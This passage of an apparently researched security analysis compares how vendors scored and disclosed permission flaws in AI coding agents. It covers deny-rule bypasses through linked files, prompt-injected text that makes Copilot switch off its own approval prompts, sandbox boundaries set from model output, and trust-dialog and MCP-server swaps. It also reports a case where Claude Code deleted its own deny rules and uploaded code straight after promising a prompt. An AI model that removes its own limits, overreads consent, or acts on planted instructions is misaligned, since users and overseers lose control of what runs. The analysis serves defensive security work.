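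The advisory's ratings for integrity and availability are puzzling, since the text describes only reading a file. The 2025 advisory rates availability loss as none, and the 2026 advisory rates it as low without describing any new harm. The change does not affect the score.

Whether the attack has preconditions is less clear. It needs a link to the forbidden file. A link already on the user's machine is a precondition, but if the attacker supplies it as part of a project, as Terra imagined, it looks more like a step in the attack. Combining the advisory's ratings for preconditions and user interaction with NVD's ratings for damage gives a CVSS 4.0 score of 6.0. Correcting NVD's CVSS 3.1 rating for user interaction gives 6.5. Both scores are medium, which seems about right.

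The rating users saw depended on which database they checked. Aqua Security's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026) suggests that NVD's High rating was in place within three days. GitLab displays the 7.5 but not the 2.3. CVELogic's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026) has both scores but leads with a "Low Risk" label and advises that no urgent action is necessary. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which adds its own notes to CVE records, assessed the flaw about ninety minutes after publication. It recorded no known exploitation, judged that attackers could not readily automate the attack, and rated the technical impact as partial.

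### Is a deny rule a weaker promise than a prompt?

Anthropic published an advisory for CVE-2026-24887, an approval prompt bypass in Claude Code, three days before the 2026 deny-rule advisory. Claude Code parsed certain commands incorrectly and could run them without asking the user. OSV's *GHSA-qgqw-h4xq-7w8w* (2026) gives the advisory's score as 7.7 (High).

The attack has the same ratings as CVE-2026-25724: over a network, low complexity, preconditions present, no privileges required and passive user interaction. The scores differ only because the deny-rule advisory (2.3) rates the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability as low, while the prompt advisory (7.7) rates all three as high.

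Anthropic gave the same ratings to another missing prompt, CVE-2026-24053, which let Claude Code write files outside the working folder. The version 3.1 ratings put these flaws in a different order:

| Flaw | What Claude Code could do | Advisory, CVSS 4.0 | Other ratings, CVSS 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-59829 | Open a file despite a deny rule | 2.3 | 6.5 (NVD) |
| CVE-2026-25724 | Read a file despite a deny rule | 2.3 | 7.5 (NVD) |
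| CVE-2026-24887 | Run commands without a prompt | 7.7 | 8.8 (NVD) |
| CVE-2026-24053 | Write outside the folder without a prompt | 7.7 | 6.5 (CERT.hr), 8.8 (GitLab) |

NVD's *CVE-2026-24053 Detail* (2026) gives the advisory score for the flaw that allowed writes. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-24053*, from Croatia's national computer emergency team, counts only the loss of integrity and scores the flaw 6.5. By that measure it is less serious than the 2026 deny-rule flaw, whereas the advisories score it more than five points higher than that flaw. GitLab assumes serious losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and scores it 8.8.

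Anthropic's documentation does not suggest that deny rules offer a weaker guarantee than permission prompts. Deny rules override all other rules and apply even in bypassPermissions mode. As of May 2026, Anthropic's *Configure permissions* stated that deny rules "block Claude from even attempting to access restricted resources". Organisations repeat this to their staff. The University of Vermont, for example, describes deny rules set by administrators as absolute and recommends such rules for paths Claude should never touch. Unlike a prompt, a deny rule also protects users who aren't paying attention.

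In its documentation, Anthropic promises only a "best-effort attempt" to apply read rules to all the built-in tools that read files. CVSS impact ratings are supposed to measure the damage an attack does, so this caveat shouldn't lower them, even if it might make a missed route look like a lesser failure.

The simplest explanation for the different scores is that the two flaws allow different amounts of damage. An attacker who can run commands can read, change and delete nearly anything the user can, while one who gets past a read rule obtains only the contents of a file. The deny-rule flaw would score only 6.0 even if its confidentiality loss were rated high, so 1.7 of the 5.4 points between the two advisories reflect a difference in what the attacker can do. The other 3.7 depend on Anthropic's judgement that reading a forbidden file is a limited loss.

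That judgement looks less consistent beside CVE-2026-24053. Its description mentions only writing files, yet the advisory rates confidentiality loss as high too. Anthropic may have reasoned that someone who can write outside the folder could alter a file that another program later runs, and so gain much wider access. That would be sensible, but a stolen private key can also lead to wider access, and the ratings in the deny-rule advisories don't reflect that.

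These four advisories aren't enough to tell whether Anthropic rates a flaw as less severe because it involves a deny rule. Both deny-rule flaws gave access to a file, while both prompt flaws allowed running commands or writing files, so the effect of the type of control on the score can't be separated from the effect of the type of damage. Separating them would require a score for a deny rule that failed to stop a destructive command, or for a missing prompt that only exposed a single file. Anthropic's release notes for January 2026 mention a bypass that could let blocked commands run, but don't give it a score.

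### What the advisories tell users

Each advisory describes the failure in a sentence or two, lists the version with the fix, and credits the reporter by HackerOne username: vinai for the 2025 deny-rule flaw, ofirh for the 2026 one, and alexbernier for both missing-prompt flaws. Each also notes that users on the standard automatic update already have the fix and recommends that everyone else install the latest version.

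The fix for the deny-rule flaws came out 13 days before the 2025 advisory and 23 days before the 2026 one. The release notes for version 2.1.7, copied in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.7*, did not mention linked files. They listed a different security fix to the permission rules, which gave people who updated by hand a reason to install the new version. But people who relied on deny rules to protect secret files did not learn from the notes that the rules had been failing.

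The 2026 advisory doesn't mention the 2025 one, so a reader would not learn from it that Anthropic had already fixed nearly the same flaw. Neither deny-rule advisory explains its score. The advisory for CVE-2026-24887 says that reliable exploitation required a way to get untrusted content in front of the model, but the deny-rule advisories mention no attacker, only a user, a rule and a link. A user had to read Terra's write-up to learn that a stranger's project could supply the link and prompt the agent to open it.

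The deny-rule advisories also don't offer a workaround for anyone who can't update, or a way to check past sessions. A user who had relied on a deny rule to protect a private key got no guidance on how to check whether Claude Code had already read it, or whether to replace it.

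## Agents that could widen their own permissions: GitHub Copilot, Codex and Claude Code

Permission limits are supposed to hold when the model goes wrong, so they can't be relied on if the model can change them. Agent products usually keep their permission rules in ordinary text files, often inside the project, so that programmers can edit the rules and share them with colleagues. An agent that can edit files can therefore change its own rules, or delete a deny rule, unless something stops it. A sandbox has the same weakness if the program sets its boundary from a value the model supplies.

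Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic published advisories between August 2025 and February 2026 for flaws that could let an agent widen its own permissions. Each flaw received a CVE and a High severity rating. Claude Code users also reported that the agent could change its own rules with no attacker involved, but those reports did not lead to a CVE.

### GitHub Copilot's approval setting

GitHub Copilot is a coding assistant from GitHub, which Microsoft owns. In mid-2025 its agent mode could change project files without asking, and it saved the changes to disk before the programmer could review them. Those files could include a setting that turned off all of Copilot's approval prompts in Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor. Text planted in a file or web page could therefore lead Copilot to change the setting and then run commands on the programmer's computer, with no prompt for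 either step.

Security researcher Johann Rehberger reported the flaw on 29 June 2025. According to Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, Rehberger's own account, Microsoft reproduced the flaw and told him a few weeks later that it was already tracking the issue. Microsoft fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-53773, in its monthly security updates on 12 August, 44 days after the report. Its advisory, copied in GCVE's *MSRC_CVE-2025-53773* (2025), also credits Markus Vervier of Persistent Security Industries and Ari Marzuk. That three people were credited suggests the flaw wasn't especially hard to spot.

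Microsoft rated the flaw Important, with a CVSS 3.1 score of 7.8. That rating fits Microsoft's severity table because the user has to trigger the planted text. The advisory also gives a temporal score of 6.8, an optional CVSS figure that accounts for available fixes and attack code. This score is lower partly because Microsoft rated attack code as "unproven", which is odd because it had reproduced the attack itself. The next rating up, "proof of concept", would have given a temporal score of 7.0, which is High instead of Medium.

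The advisory lists only Visual Studio 2022 as affected, but Rehberger had demonstrated the attack in VS Code, which is a different program. A VS Code user who looked up the advisory would have found no version to install, although Rehberger reported that the August release fixed the problem.

In a post of 27 November, collected in Intruder's *CVE-2025-53773*, Marzuk announced a bypass of the fix and noted that Microsoft had recently patched the bypass as CVE-2025-64660. STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code* (2025) lists this second flaw as Important too, with a score of 8.0, and this time the flaw's title names VS Code. Microsoft had rated the first attack as local and requiring no privileges. It rated the second as coming over a network and requiring low privileges, two changes that largely offset each other in the score. A network attack that required no privileges would have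 scored 8.8.

Approval prompts matter because the models are not a reliable defence. In tests of Copilot reported by The Stack, GitHub researcher Michael Stepankin could still reliably trick even the most resistant model. He concluded that, for now, people need to monitor what the model does. They can't do that through approval prompts if the agent can switch them off.

### Codex's sandbox boundary

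The flaw in Codex CLI, the version that runs in a terminal, affected the sandbox. Commands were supposed to write only inside the folder where the user had started the session. But the model also specifies the folder each command should run in. Codex could treat that folder as the writable area, even if it was elsewhere on the computer, and the operating system would then enforce the wrong boundary.

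OpenAI's advisory, copied in GitLab's *CVE-2025-59532* (2025), is dated 19 September 2025 and credits Tzanko Matev of Codetracer with reporting the flaw. The flaw affected versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0 but did not affect the sandbox's block on network access. Version 0.39.0 bases the sandbox boundary on the folder where the user started the session, regardless of any folder specified in the model's output. The advisory doesn't give the date of Matev's report, so the time to fix is unknown.

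NVD's *CVE-2025-59532 Detail* lists a CVSS 4.0 score of 8.6 from GitHub and no score from NVD. GitHub rated the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability as high. The integrity and availability ratings are easy to justify, because a command could overwrite or delete any file that the user could. The reason for the confidentiality rating is less obvious, because Codex's sandbox already let commands read most of the disk, and the network block made it harder to send anything out. GitHub may have reasoned, as Anthropic perhaps did with CVE-2026-24053, that write access can lead to wider access.

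### Claude Code's protected folder

Claude Code write-protects a few sensitive folders, including the one that holds its own settings. On 6 February 2026 Anthropic published advisories for two ways around this protection, both reported by HackerOne user nil221. In CVE-2026-25722, Claude Code could misidentify the folder a command would write to. In CVE-2026-25723, it failed to check certain text-editing commands properly, so they could write to the settings folder or outside the project.

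Anthropic fixed the flaws in versions 2.0.57 and 2.0.55, respectively. Both came out before 2.1.7, the January release that fixed the second deny-rule flaw, so the fixes were available at least three weeks before the advisories.

The two flaws have identical CVSS 4.0 ratings, with a score of 7.7, but they depended on different conditions. OSV's *GHSA-66q4-vfjg-2qhh* (2026) says that reliably exploiting the first required untrusted content in the material the model was reading. The second required the user to have acceptEdits mode on, according to OSV's *GHSA-mhg7-666j-cqg4* (2026). This difference doesn't affect the score because CVSS 4.0 records only whether preconditions are present.

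Anthropic published the deny-rule advisory, which scored 2.3, on the same day. The gap in scores makes some sense, because an agent that changes its settings can remove other limits.

### Similar damage, different scores

| Flaw | What the agent could change | CVSS 3.1 | CVSS 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, CVE-2025-53773 | The setting that turns off prompts | 7.8 (Microsoft) | – |
| Copilot, CVE-2025-64660 | A bypass of the first fix | 8.0 (Microsoft) | – |
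| Codex, CVE-2025-59532 | The sandbox's writable area | 8.0 (GitLab) | 8.6 (GitHub) |
| Claude Code, CVE-2026-25722 | Files in protected folders | – | 7.7 (advisory) |
| Claude Code, CVE-2026-25723 | Files in protected folders and outside the project | 8.8 (GitLab) | 7.7 (advisory) |

For every score in the table, the scorers rated the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability as high. The scores differ only because the scorers disagreed about how the attack reaches its target and what the attacker needs first.

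Under CVSS 4.0, the Claude Code flaws score lower than the Codex flaw because their advisories list preconditions. Without those preconditions, they would score 8.7. It isn't clear why the Codex advisory lists none, since something still has to lead the model to name a folder outside the project.

The products rank in the opposite order under CVSS 3.1. The 8.8 in GitLab's *CVE-2026-25723* (2026) does not account for the attack's preconditions. Rating the attack complexity as high to reflect them would lower the score to 7.5. A buyer comparing the three products by these scores could rank Codex above or below Claude Code, depending on the CVSS version.

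### Rules removed without an attacker

Roli Bosch, the founder of a company that runs experiments on language models, describes a case that involved no attacker in *Claude Code's Helpful Escalation of Privileges* (2026). Bosch was using Claude Code to prepare contributions to open-source projects and wanted to review everything before it left the machine. At Bosch's request, the agent had written deny rules into its own settings to block web access and code uploads.

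When two contributions were ready, Claude Code told Bosch to approve the uploads at the prompt. No prompt appeared, because a deny rule blocks an action outright. Bosch complained and asked how to change the settings, then added, "or just do the bash to give you full permission right now."

Claude Code removed the two rules against uploading. It told Bosch that prompts would now appear, but by Bosch's account it immediately uploaded both contributions. Afterwards it offered to restore the rules. Bosch argues that the message could be read as a question or an order, and that the agent chose the reading that let it do the most.

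The message can fairly be read as an order, but permission to change a rule does not amount to approval of the next upload, especially when the agent has just promised a prompt. The agent could have pointed Bosch to Anthropic's dialog for changing the rules, which would have answered the question without the agent having to decide what the message meant. The harm was small because Bosch had wanted to submit both contributions anyway.

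Bosch added the incident to an existing report on Claude Code's public issue tracker. Two earlier reports there came from people who were deliberately testing the permission system:

- Issue 11226, from November 2025, concerned macOS. By Bosch's account, its author tried deny rules, the sandbox and restrictions on the settings file itself, and Claude Code got past all of them. Anthropic closed the issue and locked the discussion.
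- Issue 22055, from January 2026, concerned Linux running under Windows. Its author found that Claude Code's file-editing tools ignored ask rules. This is the issue to which Bosch added the upload incident, and it was still open when Bosch wrote.

### Why these reports led to no CVE

The lack of an attacker doesn't fully explain this. CVSS requires a scorer to state where the attack comes from and what access the attacker needs, and neither question makes much sense when the user's own message prompted the agent's actions. But OpenAI's advisory for Codex doesn't mention an attacker either, only a folder that the model chose, and that flaw received a CVE and a score of 8.6.

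User consent better explains Bosch's case. People may change the rules on their own computers or ask an agent to do it. If the message was an order, Claude Code had the user's permission to remove the rules. If it was a question, removing them was a model error, which Anthropic generally treats separately from faults in the code in its bounty programme.

A permission bypass occurred only if Claude Code should have asked before editing the settings file and didn't. Bosch doesn't mention such a prompt, but also doesn't give the version or the permission mode, which both affect whether Claude Code should have asked. In bypassPermissions mode, for example, Claude Code's documented behavior is to edit its settings without asking. The prompt for such an edit can also offer to allow further edits to the settings folder for the rest of the session, at least in the versions Anthropic documented in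 November 2026.

The case for a CVE is stronger for issues 11226 and 22055. If an ask rule covered the settings file and Claude Code edited the file without asking, that was a silent approval with much the same effect as CVE-2026-25722. The clearest difference is that the user nil221 filed on HackerOne, while the others posted on the public tracker, where a post doesn't by itself start a security review. Bosch doesn't mention asking anyone to assign a CVE.

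This explanation is only partial, because Bosch doesn't say why Anthropic closed issue 11226. Anthropic may have thought the report was mistaken, or may have already known about the fault. Still, an ask rule that fails in a test with no attacker will also fail when a hostile web page is directing the agent.

### Protected settings

Anthropic and OpenAI now give an agent's own configuration special protection. Anthropic's list of protected paths includes Claude Code's settings, the settings folders of common code editors, version-control data and the scripts that run when a terminal opens. Allow rules in the settings can't pre-approve writes to these paths. Auto mode sends such writes to the classifier, while bypassPermissions mode allows them.

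Anthropic also has an optional setting that blocks writes outside the working folders. When it is on, the file-editing tools cannot change settings files in any permission mode. This is close to the protection sought in issue 11226, but it covers only those tools, not shell commands.

Auto mode also has a policy for messages like Bosch's. To lift one of the classifier's blocks, the user has to name both the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous, and the approval normally covers only that action. A request for "full permission" names neither. Because a model applies this policy, it isn't a hard guarantee, and Anthropic recommends a deny rule to anyone who needs one. How reliable that rule is depends on how well the file containing it is protected.

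OpenAI's list of protected folders was shorter in May 2026. In a project that Codex can otherwise change, the version-control folder and two folders for agent settings stay read-only. The operating system blocks writes to them, and OpenAI explains in its account of the Windows sandbox that the same limits apply to every process a command starts. Claude Code's permission checks have to predict where a command will write, and both of the February flaws occurred because the checks predicted wrongly. According to UT Austin's slides, the permission rules are the only layer of protection unless the user turns on Claude Code's optional sandbox.

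Rehberger also pointed out that developers often use several agents on the same project, so one agent might rewrite another's settings. An agent that protects only its own folder could still do this. Rehberger preferred to have a person approve every file change before the agent makes it, but that would bring back much of the approval fatigue that vendors have been trying to reduce.

### Codex's permission changes in 2026

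OpenAI removed two permission options from Codex in August 2026, only one of which had reduced supervision of the agent. The first, full-auto, let Codex run unattended jobs inside the project sandbox without approval prompts. *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (Vaughan, 2026) dates the removal to 7 August. Vaughan's later article, *Codex CLI Permission Hardening*, places it in a preview of version 0.152.0, but OpenAI's release notes list it under 0.147.0.

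According to the notes, users should name the sandbox explicitly instead of using full-auto. The change removed only a shortcut, since anyone can still run Codex in that sandbox with prompts turned off. Full access with no sandbox also remained available.

The second option was a cautious approval policy called "untrusted", which made Codex ask before running any command that could change something, even inside the sandbox. Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.149.0-alpha.4* (2026) records its removal in a preview version on 20 August. The replacement that Vaughan recommends asks only when the agent wants to go beyond the sandbox, so users who want the old checkpoints have to write rules for particular commands. If a user's settings still name the old policy, Codex stops with an error instead of silently choosing another.

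A system fails closed if it stops when it can't apply a limit. Since version 0.147.0, Codex has done this by denying network access if an update to the network policy fails. Vaughan reports a broader change in version 0.150.0 that made the Linux and Windows sandboxes block any path whose permissions they can't determine. According to the same report, earlier versions allowed access to those paths.

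The evidence for that August change is limited. Vaughan cites a third-party guide for it. *Codex CLI v0.150.0* (Vaughan, 2026), the article on that release, describes the release's two security fixes as strengthening the boundary around untrusted projects.

OpenAI made a narrower, better-documented change six months earlier. On 11 February, according to *Commit graph* (2026), a copy of OpenAI's code history, the company made the Linux and Windows sandboxes return an error if someone requested read limits that the sandboxes could not yet enforce. The change was meant to avoid "silently granting broader access than intended," according to another copy, *Commit Graph*. By default, commands could still read the whole disk, so most users would have noticed no difference.

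OpenAI continued to fix bugs that could remove limits on Codex's permissions. According to Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026), version 0.166.0, from 29 October, made Codex keep a conversation's permission settings when the user resumed or copied it. Version 0.170.0, from 18 November, fixed cases where permission updates and child threads (conversations that branch off from a main one) lost existing sandbox restrictions. OpenAI listed both among ordinary bug fixes and did not give a severity score or say whether commands had run with more access than the user intended.

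## Trusted project folders and changes made after approval

Like the agent, anyone who can add files to a project can change its settings, and other users receive those changes along with the latest code. The workspace trust dialog is meant to protect users from hostile settings.

Vendors accept that skipping this dialog is a vulnerability, but they disagree about whether an agent must ask again when the project changes. In 2025, Cursor fixed a flaw of this kind that received a CVE. When researchers reported similar behaviour in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI in February 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google declined to treat it as a vulnerability.

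### Claude Code's skipped trust dialog

In versions before 2.1.53, Claude Code set its permission mode first and then determined whether to show the trust dialog, and a project's own settings could control the mode. A stranger's project could therefore select bypassPermissions, and Claude Code would open the folder without showing the dialog and skip most later approval prompts. Anthropic recommends this mode only for isolated containers and virtual machines.

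The flaw is CVE-2026-33068. GitLab's *CVE-2026-33068* (2026) dates Anthropic's advisory to 19 March 2026, and GCVE's *CVE-2026-33068* (2026) shows that GitHub published the identifier the next day. *Claude Code Changelog* (2026), a Japanese copy of the release notes, dates version 2.1.69, which came after the fixed version, to 5 March, so the fix was at least two weeks old when the advisory came out.

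OSV's *CVE-2026-33068* (2026) gives a CVSS 4.0 score of 7.7 (High), with the same ratings as the missing-prompt flaws Anthropic disclosed in February. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-33068* lists 8.8, the CVSS 3.1 score if the scorer ignores the preconditions. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-33068* (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency knew of no exploitation but rated the technical impact as total. It had rated the impact of February's deny-rule flaw as partial.

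Anthropic accepted another trust dialog bypass a month later. In CVE-2026-40068, a hostile project could make Claude Code mistake it for a folder the user had already trusted. The attacker had to know or guess where such a folder was, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-40068* (2026). In both cases, the user had no chance to decide whether to trust the project.

### Cursor's approval by name

In the Cursor flaw, the user did give approval, but that approval later covered something else. The flaw involved the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to outside tools and data that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 (The Hacker News, *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability*, 2025). An MCP server is a program that provides such a tool, often from the user's own computer. A project's settings can list servers for the agent to start.

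Cursor asked the user to approve each of these servers but saved only the server's name. Someone could later change which program that name started, and Cursor would run the new program without asking.

The security company Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025 (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, *CVE-2025-54136*, 2025). GitHub reserved an identifier the same day (GCVE, *CVE-2025-54136*, 2025), which suggests that Cursor accepted the report almost immediately. Cursor released the fix in version 1.3 on 29 July. The CVE was published on 1 August, and Check Point published its account on 5 August.

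Since the fix, any change to an MCP server's configuration, even an added space, triggers a new approval prompt. The release notes didn't mention the vulnerability, and users got no public explanation of why they needed the fix until three days after its release.

The flaw scored 7.2 (High). MITRE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025) assumes that the attacker can already change the shared project or write files on the user's machine. In CVSS 3.1, a network attack that requires high privileges and no user interaction, and causes serious losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability, scores 7.2. The same attack would score 9.8 if it required no privileges. If the published score came from these ratings, the scorer treated the attacker's existing access as a reason to lower the severity but not to reject the report.

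### Three reports and three closures

The security company Mindgard sent its reports to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google within two weeks of one another. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* explains that Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, Google's terminal agent, all kept trusting a project after its settings changed. As with Cursor, a changed MCP server could start running with no new question to the user. The vendors didn't dispute that their products behaved this way:

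| Product | Closing status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Informative | Trust includes the project's later contents, and users should rely on code review |
| Codex CLI | Informational (P5) | The user had already trusted the project, and more prompts could cause approval fatigue |
| Gemini CLI | Won't fix (intended behaviour) | Google designed folder trust to work this way |

Besides MCP servers, Mindgard found nine other ways in which changed project files could affect Claude Code without a new approval. Some could run commands, while others could leak data or insert instructions for the model. In Codex, a project's settings could also affect the sandbox mode and approval policy. Gemini CLI did list the project's MCP servers in its first trust prompt, but it did not prompt again when they changed.

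A penetration tester who writes as Elliot Belt reported the MCP problem to Anthropic separately. Belt's *MCP Config Swap* found that Claude Code remembered approved servers only by name, as Cursor had. Belt confirmed this in version 2.1.63, which already contained the fix for the skipped trust dialog.

Anthropic closed Belt's report as Informative too. According to Belt, Anthropic reasoned that anyone who can change a project's settings already has significant trust within the project, so the attack falls outside Claude Code's threat model. Belt called this position "fair enough" but still thought the behaviour worth publishing because Cursor's version had received a CVE. Anthropic also cited its threat model in response to a report about misleading approval prompts.

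### Does trust include future changes?

The vendors' central premise is that trusting a folder means trusting whatever it contains later. The practical case for this is that a project's code changes constantly and developers routinely run the latest version. Someone who can change the settings can often also change the project's tests or build scripts, and a prompt about settings would not protect a user who runs them.

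An MCP server can run with less supervision than a project's tests. When an agent runs tests, the command goes through the permission rules and perhaps a sandbox, but a local MCP server can start as soon as the agent opens. Claude Code's optional sandbox wouldn't contain such a server because it covers only shell commands. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) examines how code in a trusted project can run before the user has typed anything.

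Mindgard mainly objects that the trust dialog doesn't tell users they are consenting to every future change by every future contributor. If a user trusts a folder in January, that trust also covers changes by someone who steals a colleague's login in March or a contractor who joins in July. The user can't limit the trust to particular contributors or to changes before a certain date.

Vendors could partly answer this objection by stating in the dialog what approval covers. Users would then know what they were accepting, but they would still have no way to notice a dangerous change.

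The premise that trusting a folder covers everything in it is weakest for MCP servers in Claude Code, because Claude Code asks about them separately. If the premise held, there would be little reason to ask again. According to Belt, this second prompt showed the program that the server would start. Belt reports that Anthropic said the second approval protects against unauthorised connections but relies on the user's trust in the project's files. Even so, a user who approved one program would hardly expect that approval to cover a different one with the same name.

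Anthropic also treats a missing first approval as a flaw. Version 2.1.69 of Claude Code included a security fix for a bug that silently enabled all of a project's MCP servers the first time Claude Code ran. Neither a user who never saw the prompt nor one who approved a different program has agreed to the program that runs. Anthropic distinguishes the two cases because the second user had already chosen to rely on the project's files.

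Mindgard itself describes the vendors' trust model as documented, so "permission bypass" is a doubtful label for the general behaviour. The same behaviour would be a bypass in Visual Studio Code, where users must confirm their trust again after an MCP server's configuration changes, according to Microsoft documentation quoted by Mindgard.

The behaviour might still count as a vulnerability under the CVE Program's rules, which recognise implicit security policies. A prompt that shows a particular program arguably implies that the approval is for that program. Neither Mindgard nor Belt mentions requesting a CVE, so this argument seems untested.

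### Is code review enough?

Anthropic told Mindgard that users should rely on ordinary development practices such as pull requests, which let others review proposed changes before they enter the project. Careful review would catch many hostile settings and also protect people who use other tools.

Mindgard argues that reviewers can easily miss a one-word change in a proposal that affects forty files, and may not know that the setting starts a program. It adds that trust dialogs exist because users can't reliably inspect every file each time they download an update.

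Review also protects some users better than others. A company can require it for every change to its own projects, but someone who downloads updates from an open-source project may have no part in the review and no way to tell how careful it was. Some projects also let trusted contributors add changes without review, so an attacker may only need to steal one of their accounts.

Mindgard compares the problem to GitHub Actions, where a maintainer may have to approve an automated job before it runs on an outside contributor's proposed change. The comparison supports giving extra scrutiny to code that runs automatically. But it is an imperfect precedent for asking every user again, because the maintainer approves the job before the change enters the project, whereas Mindgard's reports concern changes already in the project when the user opens it. Cursor and Visual Studio Code are closer comparisons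 because they ask for approval from the person whose computer will run the server.

### How many more prompts would users see?

OpenAI's reviewer warned that asking for approval again after changes could add to approval fatigue, and that several developer tools might each ask about the same change. Mindgard accepts that the overlap is a real problem, but argues that a project's MCP and hook settings often stay the same for months. By this estimate, a typical user would see no extra prompts in most weeks. (Hooks are commands that an agent product runs automatically at set points, such as the start of a session.)

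That seems plausible for an established project, but Mindgard gives no figures. The number would also depend on what counts as a change. Cursor asks even if someone only adds a space. A product that asked only when a change affected what would run, or what it could access, would interrupt people less.

Approval fatigue is common. Anthropic reported that 62% of Claude Code users had either used bypassPermissions mode or chosen not to be asked again about a shell command. But users might pay more attention to a prompt that appears only when a project's settings change than to a routine command prompt, as they seem to do with Claude Code's plans.

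Rare approval prompts still wouldn't stop every attack, since Anthropic's paid testers refused few dangerous commands even early in a session. Mindgard proposes showing the old and new settings side by side, along with the name of the person who made the change. This would give the user more information than a bare request for approval, though these sources include no test of whether people would use it well.

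Detecting changes made after approval is technically fairly simple. The product can store a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the approved settings, and compare it with a new one at the start of each session. If the two differ, it asks the user for approval again. Mindgard says Codex already calculated such a fingerprint for a project's settings but didn't use it to withdraw old trust.

Deciding which files the fingerprint should cover is harder. If the settings name a script, someone can change the script without changing the settings. If they name a package from a public registry, a malicious new version may be installed without any change to the project. Mindgard would also cover scripts that the settings refer to, which would catch some of these changes, but scripts probably change more often than settings, so users would see more prompts. OpenAI's concern about fatigue is therefore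 a stronger objection to thorough checks than to Cursor's simple one.

### Codex's second review for hooks

OpenAI has adopted this kind of check for hooks in Codex. According to OpenAI's *Hooks*, Codex ties the user's trust to a hash of each hook's definition. It skips new or changed hooks until the user reviews them, even in a trusted project. Hooks managed by an organisation's administrators don't need this review. Vaughan (2026), in *Before the First Prompt*, dates the check to version 0.129.0.

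This is close to what Mindgard requested, but it doesn't cover everything in the original report. Datadog Security Labs found that a local MCP server in a trusted Codex project could still start before the first prompt without a second review. Hook review also covered only the hook's definition, so a change to the script it runs could go unnoticed.

The hook check somewhat weakens OpenAI's fatigue argument. Hooks and MCP servers can both run code automatically, so if an extra review is acceptable when a hook changes, it is hard to see why one would be too burdensome when an MCP server changes. OpenAI may have considered hooks more dangerous or found them easier to handle first.

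### Claude Code's limits on project settings

Anthropic took a different approach and reduced what a project's settings can do. It announced in its release notes of 1 September 2026 that Claude Code would ignore bypassPermissions as a starting mode in project settings. Before version 2.1.257, the mode took effect from any settings file, according to Anthropic's settings reference. Ishikawa (2026), in *Claude Code v2.1.252 to v2.1.258 Key Updates*, gives the same date and version, and lists this as a breaking change because some users had to move the setting elsewhere.

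Anthropic says a terminal session now starts in Manual mode if a project's settings select bypassPermissions. Users can still choose bypassPermissions when they launch Claude Code or in their personal settings, and an organisation can set it centrally. A project can still select acceptEdits, which also reduces the number of prompts, but by less.

The change came roughly six months after the fix for CVE-2026-33068. That fix ensured that users saw the trust dialog before a project's choice of mode took effect, but a trusted project could still choose bypassPermissions, the most permissive mode. Claude Code has a separate warning for that mode, but according to Anthropic's current documentation, it does not reappear once a user has accepted it. Many users had probably already accepted it, since bypassPermissions was widely used.

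The newsletter writer Hightower reports that Claude Code has ignored auto mode in project settings since version 2.1.142. For a time, project settings could still turn on bypassPermissions, which is more permissive. The September release note doesn't explain why Anthropic blocked auto mode first.

Anthropic also restricted other project settings in 2026. Its release notes record most of these changes, and Ishikawa (2026), in *Claude Code v2.1.250 to v2.1.251 Key Updates*, reports the limits on environment variables, which are values that programs read when they start:

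| Date in 2026 | New limit on a project |
|---|---|
| 4 August | It can't turn on automatic remote control of a session |
| 13 August | It can't replace a search program that the sandbox uses |
| Late August | It faces restrictions on the environment variables it sets |
| 1 September | It can't start a session in bypassPermissions |
| 6 November | An extra folder can't register sources of plugins until the user trusts that folder |

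Two other changes closed gaps in Claude Code's trust checks. On 8 August, Anthropic added the trust question to a command for managing several agents. On 30 October, it made one form of code review check trust before running Git, the version control program. Anthropic listed both among ordinary changes, although, like CVE-2026-33068, they concern whether anything from a project takes effect before the user has trusted it.

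Unlike new prompts, limits on project settings protect users who don't read prompts. They also reduce the harm from a hostile change, whether or not the user agreed to trust later changes. But Anthropic can remove an option only if projects can do without it. Many projects have good reason to supply MCP servers, and the September change to permission modes does not make Claude Code ask again when one of those servers starts a different program.

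## Approval prompts that named the wrong file: one flaw, six vendors

In early 2026, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz found that several coding agents asked users to approve an edit to a harmless project file but edited a sensitive file elsewhere. Some products made the edit before showing the prompt. The cause was a symbolic link, as in Claude Code's deny-rule flaws. These prompts were wrong from the start, whereas in the disputes over trusted folders, users approved something that later changed.

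Wiz's *GhostApproval*, published on 8 July 2026, covers six products. Cursor, Windsurf and Google Antigravity are code editors with agents built in. Amazon Q Developer and Augment add an agent to existing editors. The sixth product is Claude Code. Wiz reported the flaw to all six vendors within three weeks, so their responses are more directly comparable than most.

SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Tools Tricked Into Hacking Developer Machine via Decades-Old Technique* notes that Google owns Wiz, so Wiz was judging its owner's product alongside five competitors' products. It still rated the Antigravity flaw critical. But Wiz is the only source for the dates of Google's response, whereas public records exist for Amazon's and Cursor's.

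### Six reports in three weeks

| Product | Reported | Acknowledged | Severity and who set it | CVE | Fix | Days from report to fix | Status on 8 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augment | 12 February (reading files), 14 February (editing) | 24 February | Critical (Wiz) | None | None | None after 144 | In progress |
| Claude Code | 14 February | 15 February | Disputed | None | Anthropic dates a warning to 5 February | – | Rejected |
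| Google Antigravity | 26 February | 26 February | Critical (Wiz) | Google was considering one | 22 May | 85 | Fixed |
| Cursor | 27 February | 2 March | Critical, 9.3 (GitHub) | CVE-2026-50549 | 2 April, version 3.0 | 34 | Fixed |
| Windsurf | 2 March | 23 June | Critical (Wiz) | None | None | None after 128 | In progress |
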